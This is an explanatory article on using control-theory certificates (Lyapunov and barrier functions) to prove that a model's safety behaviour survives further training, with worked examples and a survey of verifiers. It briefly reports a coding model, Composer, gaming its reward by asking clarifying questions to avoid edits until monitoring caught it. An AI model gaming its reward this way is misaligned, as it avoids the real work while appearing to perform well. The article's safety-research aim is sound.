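# Can learned certificates prove that a model's behaviour persists through further training?

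## What would it mean to certify that a behaviour survives training?

In control engineering, a certificate is a mathematical function used to prove something about a system's entire future behaviour without simulating it. Lyapunov functions, the best-known kind, are used to prove that a system settles to an equilibrium, and barrier functions that it stays out of unsafe states. The theory is more than a century old, but engineers mostly designed these functions by hand, one system at a time, until general methods for constructing them arrived in the past decade or so, according to Dawson, Gao and Fan's *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022). Many researchers now train neural networks to serve as certificates, and these learned certificates have been used with controllers for walking robots, quadrotors and groups of more than 1,000 agents.

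A machine learning model also changes in small steps as its developer keeps training it. The developer may want some behaviour to survive these changes. For example, a chatbot that refuses to help build weapons should still refuse after next month's update. Regulators have a stake in this too. The EU AI Act exempts a learning system's changes from re-assessment if the developer specified them in the original assessment, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications in advance. Usama and Qadir point out in *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) that both rules presuppose evidence that an update changed only what the developer declared. A certificate in the control engineer's sense would be very strong evidence, if anyone could construct one for a model in training.

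### Weights and training steps

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes numbers that encode an image or text, multiplies them by other numbers, adds further numbers, applies a simple fixed function (such as replacing negative values with zero), and repeats this through many layers. The multipliers and the added numbers are the network's weights, written θ. Large language models have billions of them. One complete setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight.

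Training moves that point. The trainer chooses a loss, which measures how bad the network's outputs are, and computes its gradient on a small batch of examples. The gradient is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so the training rule steps the other way:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight moves to 0.48. Every other weight moves at the same time by its own amount, and then the next batch arrives.

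Fine-tuning continues training from an already trained model, using new data. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) write the new weights as θ′ = θ + u, where θ is the original weights and u is the total change. Such updates can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data is harmless, as Entesari and Fazlyab note in *Beyond Average Safety* (2026).

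Online learning is training that continues while people use the system. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that turns users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights and releases a new version as often as every five hours, provided it passes a set of tests. Composer's behaviour drifted at least once during this training. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, so training made it more likely to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The editing rate fell until the team noticed the drop in monitoring and changed the reward.

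### A marble in a bowl

A marble in a salad bowl 10 cm deep can illustrate some basic terms from control theory. The marble's *state* is its position and velocity. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the present one, based on gravity, the slope of the bowl and friction. The *unsafe set* contains every state in which the marble has gone over the rim.

If the marble is released at rest 6 cm above the bottom, an energy argument shows that it will never get out. A simulation could only follow it for a limited time, from that one starting point. The marble's energy is the sum of a part due to height and a part due to motion, and friction can only reduce the total. To go over the rim, the marble needs at least the energy it would have at rest at 10 cm. It started with the energy of a marble at rest at 6 cm, so it stays in. The same argument covers every other starting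 state with no more energy than that. Together, those states form an *invariant set*, a set that the system never leaves once it is inside, and the energy function is the *certificate*. Dawson and colleagues suggest thinking of a Lyapunov function as a generalised energy. For a system with no obvious physical energy, we have to find a function that plays the same role.

Suppose next that a child keeps bumping the table. The bumps are an *input*, meaning that they affect the next state without being part of it. A gentle bump adds a little energy, which friction may remove before the next one, but a hard shove knocks the marble onto the floor. The proof therefore needs an extra premise about how hard and how often the child may bump the table. Inputs in training are more like the child's bumps than like the inputs in robotics, which are usually steering commands that an engineer chooses in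 order to help.

### From the bowl to the weights

The whole idea of certifying behaviour through training rests on a translation between these two settings.

| Control theory | The marble | A model in training |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and velocity | The weights θ |
| Dynamics | Gravity, slope, friction | The training rule |
| Outside input | Bumps to the table | The training data |
| Unsafe set | Over the rim | Every setting of the weights whose behaviour violates the property |
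| Invariant set | States with too little energy to escape | A set of weights that no permitted training step leaves |

Write F(θ, B) for the weights that one training step produces from weights θ and batch B. A certificate of persistence then amounts to a set S in weight space that meets these conditions:

- S contains the model's present weights.
- S contains no unsafe weights.
- For every θ in S and every permitted batch B, F(θ, B) is also in S.

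If all of them hold, the behaviour survives one step, and so a second, and so any number.

Researchers already use this translation. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) treat training as a non-linear dynamical system and ask which weights it can reach when someone alters the data. Entesari and Fazlyab define a safe set in weight space, treat gradient descent as the dynamics, and use the condition from barrier functions to keep the weights inside the set. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a "locally invariant domain", a connected region of weights in which every point satisfies the property. The term is slightly misleading for readers from control theory, because the definition covers only the first two conditions on S, so ordinary training could leave the region. They meet the third condition separately, by moving any update that lands outside the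 region back into it.

The meaning of a certificate depends largely on which training data it permits. Sosnin and colleagues start from a known dataset and allow limited changes to it, such as altering or replacing up to n examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow any dataset. Plain gradient descent cannot be expected to keep a behaviour in that case, since the data could contain only demonstrations of the opposite behaviour, so the training rule has to change. A rule that never changes the weights would satisfy their definition, as they observe, so a certificate is useful only if it leaves the model room to learn.

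The comparison with the marble is imperfect in a way that matters. Friction drains the marble's energy whatever else happens, and the certificate gets this for free. Training has a quantity that tends to fall as well, namely the loss on the new task, but that loss measures success at the new task and may have nothing to do with refusals. No known force in ordinary fine-tuning pulls the weights back towards safe behaviour. (A smaller wrinkle: some popular training rules, such as Adam, keep running averages of past gradients, and those averages then belong to the state along with the weights.)

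### Nobody can see whether the weights are unsafe

Deciding whether a single setting of the weights belongs to the unsafe set is a verification problem in itself, even before considering training. The setting is a list of perhaps billions of numbers, and whether it is safe depends on what the model would do with every input it could receive. It is much easier to check whether a marble is on the floor or how far a robot is from a wall.

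An annual competition sets problems of this kind. In the edition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each task consists of a network with fixed weights, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. In a typical task, the network classifies handwritten digits, and the tool must determine whether the label for one image stays correct under every pixel change within a set limit. A tool earns points for proving the property or finding an input that violates it, and nothing if it runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, and according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), it becomes difficult in practice for networks of more than a few million neurons.

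This is also hard in theory. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classes standard verification as co-NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known method can always determine quickly whether one exists. Wurm also shows that letting the weights vary, even within very narrow limits, moves the problem into a class believed to be harder still. A certificate of persistence involves this second problem, because it must establish that the output is acceptable for every setting of the weights in S and every relevant input.

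Language models add the difficulty of specifying which inputs a certificate should cover. For a digit classifier, simple inequalities can define the set of images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a fixed amount. Nobody has written inequalities that pick out the harmful requests from all possible strings of text.

### Three forms of the property

"The model refuses harmful requests" is too vague to prove. It can be made precise in at least three ways, which differ a good deal in the behaviour they allow.

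One option is to require that the model refuse **every input** in a set X of requests. Control engineers are used to this form, which allows no rare failures. But someone has to define X, and the guarantee doesn't cover requests they forget to include. The property is also very hard to satisfy, because a single oddly phrased request in X that gets a harmful answer makes it false, and a false property can't be certified.

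Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require a property to hold **on average over a distribution**. They score each output for how badly it violates the property, and require the expected score to be at most some δ when inputs come from a distribution P. "Refuses at least 99% of harmful requests" is a property of this kind, but the requests the model doesn't refuse could all concern the same weapon. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports a real case of such unevenness, in which the model Airavata complied harmfully with 4.22% of the toxic prompts in one benchmark, but with 8.99% of those aimed at people with mental disabilities. The bound is also weak against attackers, because they don't draw their requests from P.

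Entesari and Fazlyab prove that the average degradation in a graded score can be small even when a fixed share of examples degrades severely. Suppose fine-tuning is allowed to worsen the score by up to 0.1 on average. An update that worsens it by 1.5 on 5% of the examples and leaves the rest unchanged passes, because the average is only 0.075. If the score is the negative log-probability of a safe answer, as in their work, the safe answer has become about four and a half times less likely on those examples.

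For Entesari and Fazlyab, a behaviour survives training if, on a fixed list of prompts with safe answers, no more than a set share of entries have scores that worsen by more than a threshold τ. In their main experiments the list has 5,000 entries, τ is 0.1 and the cap is 5%, so up to 250 entries may get worse by any amount. The property doesn't cover anything off the list, including the same request in other words or another language. They name the fixed list as a limitation, and *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) provides evidence that refusals vary with wording. The score is also relative to the model before fine-tuning, so preserving that model's behaviour preserves its flaws. One of their reference models still gave harmful answers to 35% of held-out harmful prompts after safety training.

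A model that refuses everything passes in all of these forms, so a sensible specification also needs a clause about harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation across 21 models between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of complying with harmful ones, so neither rate can be used to estimate the other.

Another model usually decides whether an answer is harmful. The 35% above comes from a classifier that gives each answer a probability of harm, with a cut-off at 0.4. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judge models, the judges agreed closely on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.356). Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other, so it would meet a requirement of "at most 1%" only under the first. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently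 Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that some judges contradict themselves when the same answer is translated or paraphrased.

Overall compliance rates can be steadier than individual labels. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three extra judges agreed with the main one on only 85% to 91% of responses to harmful queries, yet the overall compliance rate stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% whichever judge did the scoring. Still, that spread is nearly one percentage point, and a 99% requirement allows only one percentage point of failures. Any certificate about refusals is therefore about what a particular judge would score, so the statement of the property should name the judge.

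### Tested, statistically bounded, proved

The form of a property is one thing and the strength of the evidence for it another.

A property is *tested* when someone has tried the model on some inputs and looked at the results. Cursor's checks before each release are tests in this sense. Tests catch many problems, but by themselves they guarantee nothing about how the model behaves on untried inputs.

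A property is *statistically bounded* when the inputs were a random sample from a stated distribution and a calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with a stated chance of being wrong. If a model refuses all of 299 randomly drawn harmful requests, its failure rate on that distribution is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a model that failed 1% of the time would refuse all 299 less than one time in twenty. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality because it works for any score with fixed limits, but it gives a looser bound and would need about 15,000 samples with no failures to reach the same conclusion. Both bounds apply only to the weights that produced the answers. After the next update, the tester has to draw a new sample or find an argument that also covers the new weights.

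A property is *proved* when a sound verifier has established it for every case in its scope. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property true, and *complete* if it can also confirm every true property. A complete verifier's running time grows exponentially in the worst case, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, so faster tools are incomplete. When an incomplete tool fails to find a proof, the property may still be true.

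For a fixed list of 5,000 examples and one fixed setting of the weights, running the model on every example settles the listed-examples form of the property, since there are no other cases. The same list becomes hard only when the claim has to hold for every setting of the weights that further training might produce. A single certificate can also combine different grades of strength. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on the average score over a sample of inputs for every setting of the weights in a region, then use statistics to extend the result from the sample to the distribution, so their guarantee is a proof with respect to the weights but a statistical bound with respect to the inputs.

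## How do Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates prove something for all time?

The energy argument for the marble relies on the fact that friction keeps the energy from rising at any moment. Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates work the same way. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe the general method as replacing a condition on whole trajectories with a condition on each state. This helps because calculating one step from one state is quick, while following infinitely many trajectories forever is impossible.

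A system small enough to work out by hand shows how this goes. Its state is a single number x, and at each step

x(next) = f(x) = 0.5x + x³

Zero is an equilibrium, since a system at zero stays there. Starting from 0.7, the state moves to 0.693, 0.679 and 0.653, and continues towards zero. Starting from 0.72, it moves to 0.733, 0.761, 0.821, 0.964 and 1.377, and then grows without limit. The boundary between these two behaviours is at |x| = √0.5, about 0.707, where a step leaves the size of x unchanged.

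### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state. On some set of states around the equilibrium, it has to satisfy these conditions:

- V is zero at the equilibrium.
- V is above zero at every other state.
- V(f(x)) < V(x) at every other state, so each step lowers V.

For the example, take V = x². One step multiplies V by (0.5 + x²)², which is less than 1 when x² is less than 0.5. So V decreases exactly when 0 < |x| < 0.707.

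The proof uses the *sublevel set* at level c, which contains every state with V(x) ≤ c. Suppose V decreases throughout this set, except at the equilibrium. If x is in the set, then V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ c, so f(x) is in the set too. The same reasoning applies to every later state, so the set is invariant. In the example, c = 0.36 gives the set |x| ≤ 0.6.

To prove that x converges to the equilibrium as well as staying in the set, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), uses a slightly stronger third condition, which requires V to lose at least a fixed fraction κ of its value at every step. On |x| ≤ 0.6, each step multiplies V by at most 0.86², or about 0.74, so κ = 0.26 works. After ten steps V is at most 0.018. V keeps shrinking towards zero, so x must too.

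The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. Any sublevel set that passes the test above lies inside it. In the example, the sublevel sets expand to fill |x| < 0.707 as c approaches 0.5 from below. This is the true region of attraction, because a state at 0.707 stays there and a larger one grows. Such an exact match is unusual, and a poorly shaped V may certify only a small part of the region.

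It matters that the set is a sublevel set, because a system can leave other regions where V decreases. For instance, V decreases throughout 0.3 ≤ x ≤ 0.6, but a system that starts there soon leaves at the lower end. Li and colleagues address a related problem. Engineers usually check V only inside some box of states, so they also have to show that no step from the sublevel set lands outside the box.

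For a continuous-time system with velocity f(x), the third condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, which means that V decreases as the system moves.

### Barrier certificates

Safety asks for less than convergence. The system may wander wherever it likes, provided it never enters the unsafe set. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed proving this with a function B that meets three conditions, given here for a system that moves in steps:

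- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0, so no step crosses from one side to the other.

The proof is by induction. B is at most zero at the start, and the third condition ensures that if B is at most zero at one step, it is also at most zero at the next. B therefore stays at most zero at every step. Every unsafe state has B above zero, so the system never reaches one.

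Suppose the example starts with |x| ≤ 0.5 and the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 1. Then B = x² − 0.5 is a barrier certificate. It is at most −0.25 on the initial states and at least 0.5 on the unsafe ones. If x² ≤ 0.5, a step multiplies x by 0.5 + x², which is at most 1, so |x| doesn't grow and B stays at or below zero.

Arguing directly from "|x| is below 1", without B, fails even though the statement is true of every state the system visits. The induction must also cover states like 0.9, which the system never visits but the statement allows, and a step from 0.9 would land at 1.18. The usual strategy, according to *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025), is to prove something stronger, here that |x| is at most 0.707. Another remedy, used in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), is to assume that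 the last K states were all on the good side and show that the next one is too. That wouldn't work for "|x| is below 1" with any K, since a system that starts with |x| close enough above 0.707 can stay below 1 for any number of steps before it crosses.

*Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023) uses a stricter definition, in which no step from any state may increase B. The function x² − 0.5 fails this test, because a step from 0.8 raises it from 0.14 to 0.33. The stricter condition makes B easier to find, because the average of any two functions that satisfy it also satisfies it. The valid functions therefore form a convex set, which standard optimisation methods can search. Prajna and Jadbabaie also accept a stricter condition to get a convex problem in continuous time, and use its solution to start the search for a less conservative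 one.

Murali and colleagues prove that, at least in discrete time, every safe system has a certificate even in their strict sense. One such certificate sets B to 0 on every state the system can reach and 1 on all others, which in the example means 0 for |x| ≤ 0.5 and 1 elsewhere. This is little help in finding a certificate, because someone who already knew the reachable states would have little need for one. But because every safe system has a certificate, we can't tell from a failed search whether the system is safe.

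Every Lyapunov function gives a family of barriers through its sublevel sets, as Dawson and colleagues note. Here V − c is a barrier for any c from 0.25 to 0.5. A barrier doesn't always give a Lyapunov function, because a Lyapunov function also makes *every* smaller sublevel set invariant, so the system can never move back outwards. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider this too restrictive for safety. For example, a robot that has to stay in a room doesn't need to keep moving closer to the middle.

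If a system moves continuously, checking the boundary of the safe set is enough, because the system has to pass through the boundary to leave. Mitio Nagumo proved a theorem to this effect in the 1940s. A system that moves in jumps can jump over the boundary from well inside the set, so the no-crossing condition has to hold at every state with B ≤ 0. Training moves the weights in jumps, so it needs this broader check, which is harder.

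When chance affects each step, a barrier certificate B can bound the probability of failure. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 on unsafe states, and must not increase on average. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B's starting value, so a system that starts where B = 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of reaching one. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (Prajna, 2005) used this kind of function to compute such bounds.

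(Dawson and colleagues also cover a third kind of certificate, the contraction metric, which proves that neighbouring trajectories draw closer together and so suits a robot that has to track a moving target.)

### Control barrier functions

So far the system has run by itself. A robot's controller also chooses an input u at every step, such as a steering angle, and the next state is f(x, u). A *control barrier function* tells the engineer which inputs are acceptable at each moment. The usual convention reverses the sign, so that the safe set is where h(x) ≥ 0 and h plays the part of −B. For every safe state, some available input must satisfy

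h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

where γ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. If the controller always picks such an input, then after k steps h is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value, which cannot be negative. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves safety with this one-line recursion.

The decay constant γ sets how fast the system may approach the boundary. With γ = 1, the next state only has to be safe. Smaller values force h to decay more slowly and keep the state further from the boundary, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains. Suppose the example has an input u, so that x(next) = 0.5x + x³ + u, and h = 0.5 − x². At x = 0.6, h is 0.14, and with u = 0 the state would move to 0.516.

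| γ | h(next) must be at least | Largest upward push allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.191 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.140 |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.096 |

Suppose the robot's ordinary controller, which doesn't account for safety, proposes a push of 0.25. That would take x to 0.766, outside the safe set. A *safety filter* replaces the push with the nearest acceptable value, which is 0.191 if γ is 1, and leaves acceptable pushes unchanged. Finding the nearest value is quick for many continuous-time systems, but Wang and colleagues warn that the discrete-time problem is generally non-convex, so solvers offer weaker guarantees. Entesari and Fazlyab apply the same idea to fine-tuning, where they filter the weight update instead of the push.

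According to Ames and colleagues, earlier control barrier functions required an input that kept h from falling at all. This would prevent a robot in the middle of a room from stepping towards any wall. The modern condition lets h fall while the system is away from the boundary of the safe set.

A control barrier function h has to exclude both the unsafe states and any states that look safe but from which the controller can no longer avoid the unsafe ones. The unsafe states in the example begin at |x| = 1, which suggests h = 1 − x². But from 0.95 the state moves to 1.33 unless the controller pushes back by at least 0.33. If its strongest push is 0.2, no available input satisfies the condition, so this h is not a control barrier function.

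### What the proof takes for granted

Everything above assumes that f is known. Suppose the true rule is 0.6x + x³ instead of 0.5x + x³. Then x² − 0.5 is no longer a barrier, since a step from 0.7 leads to 0.763. The system is still safe from |x| ≤ 0.5, but it needs a different proof. If the true rule is 0.8x + x³, the system is unsafe, because starting from 0.5 it passes 1 on its fifth step.

Engineers can allow for some of what they don't know about a system by treating it as a disturbance with a known limit, like the child who bumps the table. Li and colleagues prove that if V would otherwise lose a fraction κ at each step, and a disturbance adds at most v to V, the system stays in the sublevel set at level ρ as long as v ≤ κρ. At the edge of the set, the loss is then at least as big as the gain. In the example, κρ is about 0.094 for |x| ≤ 0.6, so the state stays in that range even if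 x is pushed by up to 0.084 in the worst direction at every step. The theorem needs the restoring force as well as the limit, because with κ = 0 even tiny pushes could add up until the state left the set.

The proof also requires someone to specify the state and the unsafe set. The tutorial by Wang and colleagues uses the example of a vehicle on a race track. Its state is five numbers (two for position, then heading, speed and turning rate), and the unsafe set consists of positions off the track and speeds or turning rates outside fixed limits. For a model in training, the unsafe set is harder to specify than the state, but the developer wrote the training rule that updates the state and so knows it better than a roboticist knows the friction acting on a vehicle.

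In continuous time, an unsafe system can also pass the boundary test if the slope of h is zero on the boundary. Suppose x falls steadily at a rate of 1, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and h = x³. At x = 0 the slope of h is zero, so h isn't decreasing at that instant and the test passes, yet x continues below zero. The theorem for control barrier functions therefore requires a non-zero slope on the boundary. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier statement of the theorem did not spell this out.

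### Why finding the function is hard

Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in 1892 that a suitable V proves stability, and later mathematicians showed that large classes of stable systems must have one. Those results don't show how to find it. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) report in *Global Lyapunov functions* that systematic constructions are known only in a few special cases. One is stable linear systems, which always have a quadratic V that standard software can compute. For other systems, engineers have usually used the physics to build V by hand as a kind of energy, as Abate (2025) explains in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. This works less well when the system has no physics to suggest an energy.

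Polynomial methods automate part of the job. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so if a computer can rewrite an expression as one, it has proved that the expression is never below zero. In the example,

V(x) − V(f(x)) = (0.5 − x²)(x⁴ + 1.5x²)

The second factor is a sum of squares, and the first is at least zero whenever x² ≤ 0.5. So V never rises in that range, and the proof is algebra that anyone can check. *Sum-of-squares* software searches for V and such identities at the same time. Prajna and Jadbabaie used it to construct their barriers.

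These methods become impractical as the number of variables grows. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables, 1,001 in ten, and about 4.6 million in a hundred. Alfarano and colleagues report that the tools fail once a system has more than a few variables. The methods also need dynamics that are polynomial or can be recast as polynomial. Another classical approach computes the largest possible safe set on a grid of states, but at 100 points per dimension, even the vehicle, whose state is five numbers, would need ten billion grid points.

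Alfarano and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write V as a formula. On randomly generated polynomial systems, it found a Lyapunov function for 10.1%, compared with 2.1% for the best existing methods. Most work on learned certificates instead uses the network itself as the function, with the state as input and the value of V or B as output.

The case for using neural networks as certificates is mostly practical. Large enough networks and polynomials of high enough degree can both approximate any continuous function, but networks grow more slowly with the number of variables, as Dawson and colleagues point out. Their certificate for a pendulum uses two hidden layers of 64 units, and the same design with a hundred inputs would have fewer than 11,000 weights. A network that small might not be able to represent a valid certificate for a given hundred-variable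 system, but a computer can train it. The engineer gives up the algebraic identity, however. Training only pushes the network to satisfy the conditions at sampled states, so someone still has to prove that they hold at all the others.

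## How is a neural certificate trained and then verified?

Most researchers use *counterexample-guided synthesis*, a loop between a learner and a verifier, to get from sampled states to a proof about all states. The learner proposes a certificate, and the verifier either proves that it meets the conditions throughout a region or returns a state where it fails. If it fails, the learner adds that state to its training data and tries again. Abate explains that the learner needs only samples of the system's behaviour, while the verifier uses everything known about the model.

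### One loop by hand

This system has two state variables:

x1(next) = 0.5x1 + x2

x2(next) = 0.5x2

Both variables end up at zero, but x1 can grow on the way. From (0, 1) the state moves to (1, 0.5), then (1, 0.25), then (0.75, 0.125).

Let the learner use V = x1² + c·x2², with one adjustable number c in place of a network's weights. For any c above zero, V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, so only the decrease condition is in doubt. The learner scores each training state x with a loss:

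max(0, V(next state) − V(x) + margin)

The loss is zero if the certificate V falls by at least the margin, here 0.025, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. A certificate that might go negative needs a second term to penalise negative values.

In round 1, the learner starts with c = 1 and a single training state, (1, 0). From there, V falls from 1 to 0.25, so the loss is zero. The verifier checks all states and returns the counterexample (1, 1), from which the system moves to (1.5, 0.5) and V rises from 2 to 2.5.

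**Round 2.** The loss at (1, 1) is 1.275 − 0.75c, so gradient descent raises c until the loss reaches zero at c = 1.7. V now falls at (1, 1), though only from 2.7 to 2.675. The verifier returns the counterexample (2/3, 1), which leads to (4/3, 1/2), and V rises from about 2.14 to 2.20.

**Round 3.** The learner has to raise c again. With the same margin it would stop at about 1.81, and with a larger one it might go on to c = 4. The verifier can now settle the matter with algebra:

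V(x) − V(next state) = 0.75(x1 − (2/3)x2)² + (0.75c − 4/3)x2²

If c is above 16/9 (about 1.78), the right-hand side is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. Every such c gives a valid Lyapunov function, so c = 4 works for the whole plane.

The second counterexample, (2/3, 1), happened to lie in the direction where V performs worst. Had the verifier returned (0.5, 1) instead, the learner could have tried c = 1.76, which satisfies the decrease condition at every state found so far but fails at others. With no margin, the learner could keep approaching 16/9 and never pass it. In general, the loop is not guaranteed to end.

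### The loop in practice

Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao helped to establish this approach with *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). They trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together and used the solver dReal to find counterexamples. The FOSSIL tools, released in 2021 and 2024, implement the loop as general software for Lyapunov functions, barrier certificates and related properties.

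A recent version comes from Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. They work on two standard problems, balancing an inverted pendulum and steering a vehicle along a circular path, each with two state variables. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the controller network to imitate a standard linear controller. Training everything together from random weights often fails.
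2. Train V to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions under that controller.
3. Train V and the controller together.
4. Run the verifier. If it finds counterexamples, keep them in the training data and go back to step 3.

Verification takes a lot of computation, so steps 2 and 3 include a faster search for violations. The search starts from random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that increases V(next state) − V(x), while keeping it inside the region. This is the same gradient method that trains the network, applied to the state instead of the weights. Any violation it finds is real, but the search can get stuck and miss violations, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

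After a successful proof, the region is enlarged one ring at a time, without retraining, until the verifier cannot prove that the certificate holds on the next ring.

### What the verifier's answer means

Verifiers usually look for a state that breaks the conditions. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2026) combines every way to fail in one formula. The systems it covers switch between several modes, each with its own V. A state satisfies the formula if some V is not positive there, fails to decrease, or doesn't drop when the system makes a permitted switch. If no state in the region satisfies the formula, the certificate is valid.

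*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers check such a formula directly. A solver returns "unsat" if no state satisfies the formula, which is a proof, or "sat" along with a state that does, which is a counterexample. When the formula contains only polynomials, an exact solver such as Z3 could in principle always reach an answer, but it often runs out of time.

Sines and exponentials are harder, so many researchers handle them with dReal, which works with a tolerance δ. An "unsat" result is still a proof that no state satisfies the formula. A "δ-sat" result means only that some state would satisfy the formula if every inequality were loosened by δ, so *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats it as inconclusive. In the example above, c = 1.78 is valid, but V falls by only about 0.0017 at (2/3, 1). With δ = 0.01, dReal could return δ-sat there, and the engineer would not know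 whether the certificate is wrong.

Near the equilibrium this happens for every c, because the decrease in V shrinks to zero. Many researchers therefore exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the check, which weakens the conclusion. Huang and colleagues conclude that the system ends up inside the ball, but don't show that it converges to the equilibrium. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that even this kind of practical guarantee needs further conditions.

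*Mixed-integer programming* suits networks built from ReLU functions. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and a binary variable records which. Once all these variables are fixed, the network is a linear formula. The solver looks for the largest value of V(next state) − V(x) in a given cell of the state space. If that value is below zero, V decreases at the next step from every state in the cell. With 30 undecided ReLUs there are about a billion combinations, but a good solver can rule out most of them without checking each one.

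This encoding is exact for the network but can't exactly represent the sine in the pendulum's dynamics, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli replace the dynamics in each cell with linear upper and lower bounds. The solver's answer is then an upper bound on the true maximum. A negative answer still proves that the condition holds throughout the cell, but a positive one may be a false alarm.

*Bound propagation* computes guaranteed limits on a network's output for a whole box of inputs, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives limits of −1 and 2 for ReLU(z) − z. The true range is 0 to 1. The interval limits are too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, even though both contain the same z.

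Li and colleagues describe the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which bounds ReLU(z) with linear functions of z. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least z and at most 0.5z + 0.5. ReLU(z) − z is therefore between 0 and 0.5 − 0.5z, which gives its exact range of 0 to 1.

In most networks even linear limits are too loose over a large box, so the tool splits the box and tries again on each piece. This is called *branch and bound*. Take c = 4 in the example, and let x1 and x2 each run from 0.5 to 1. The decrease in V is

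0.75x1² − x1x2 + 2x2²

Minimising each term separately gives a lower limit of 0.1875 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.3125, which is inconclusive. Halving both sides of the box makes four smaller boxes, and the same calculation gives them lower limits of about 0.13, 0.17, 0.55 and 0.56. All are positive, so V decreases throughout the original box.

Li and colleagues usually start with a gradient search for counterexamples, then run one pass of bound propagation, and only then begin splitting. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

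| Verifier | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact SMT solver, polynomial conditions | Yes | Yes, given unlimited time |
| dReal | Yes | No; it can miss properties that hold by less than its tolerance |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes | Yes for ReLU networks with piecewise-linear dynamics; no if fixed linear limits replace the dynamics |
| Bound propagation, one pass | Yes | No |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | Yes | Yes, given unlimited time, if the property holds with some margin |

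The "sound" column assumes exact arithmetic and a correctly written tool, which the next section examines.

Bound propagation has become popular because graphics processors can handle tens of thousands of boxes in parallel. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with dReal on identical trained networks. Bound propagation finished one problem in 1.66 seconds and another in 5.83 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. On two more problems, dReal timed out, while bound propagation took 25 seconds on the first and 145 seconds on the second, whose network had more than 65,000 weights. These times cover a single check of a finished network, so a loop with many rounds would need many such checks.

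Even a small network can be slow to verify. In the same experiments, one with two hidden layers of 64 units took 36 minutes and about three million regions. Verification also gets harder as the number of state variables grows. Halving every side of a box produces 4 pieces in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten, and more than 10³⁰ in a hundred. Tools reduce the work by splitting only the side that seems to matter most, but they have no general way to avoid this growth. If the state is a model's weights, it has many millions of dimensions even for a small language model.

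### Networks that satisfy some conditions automatically

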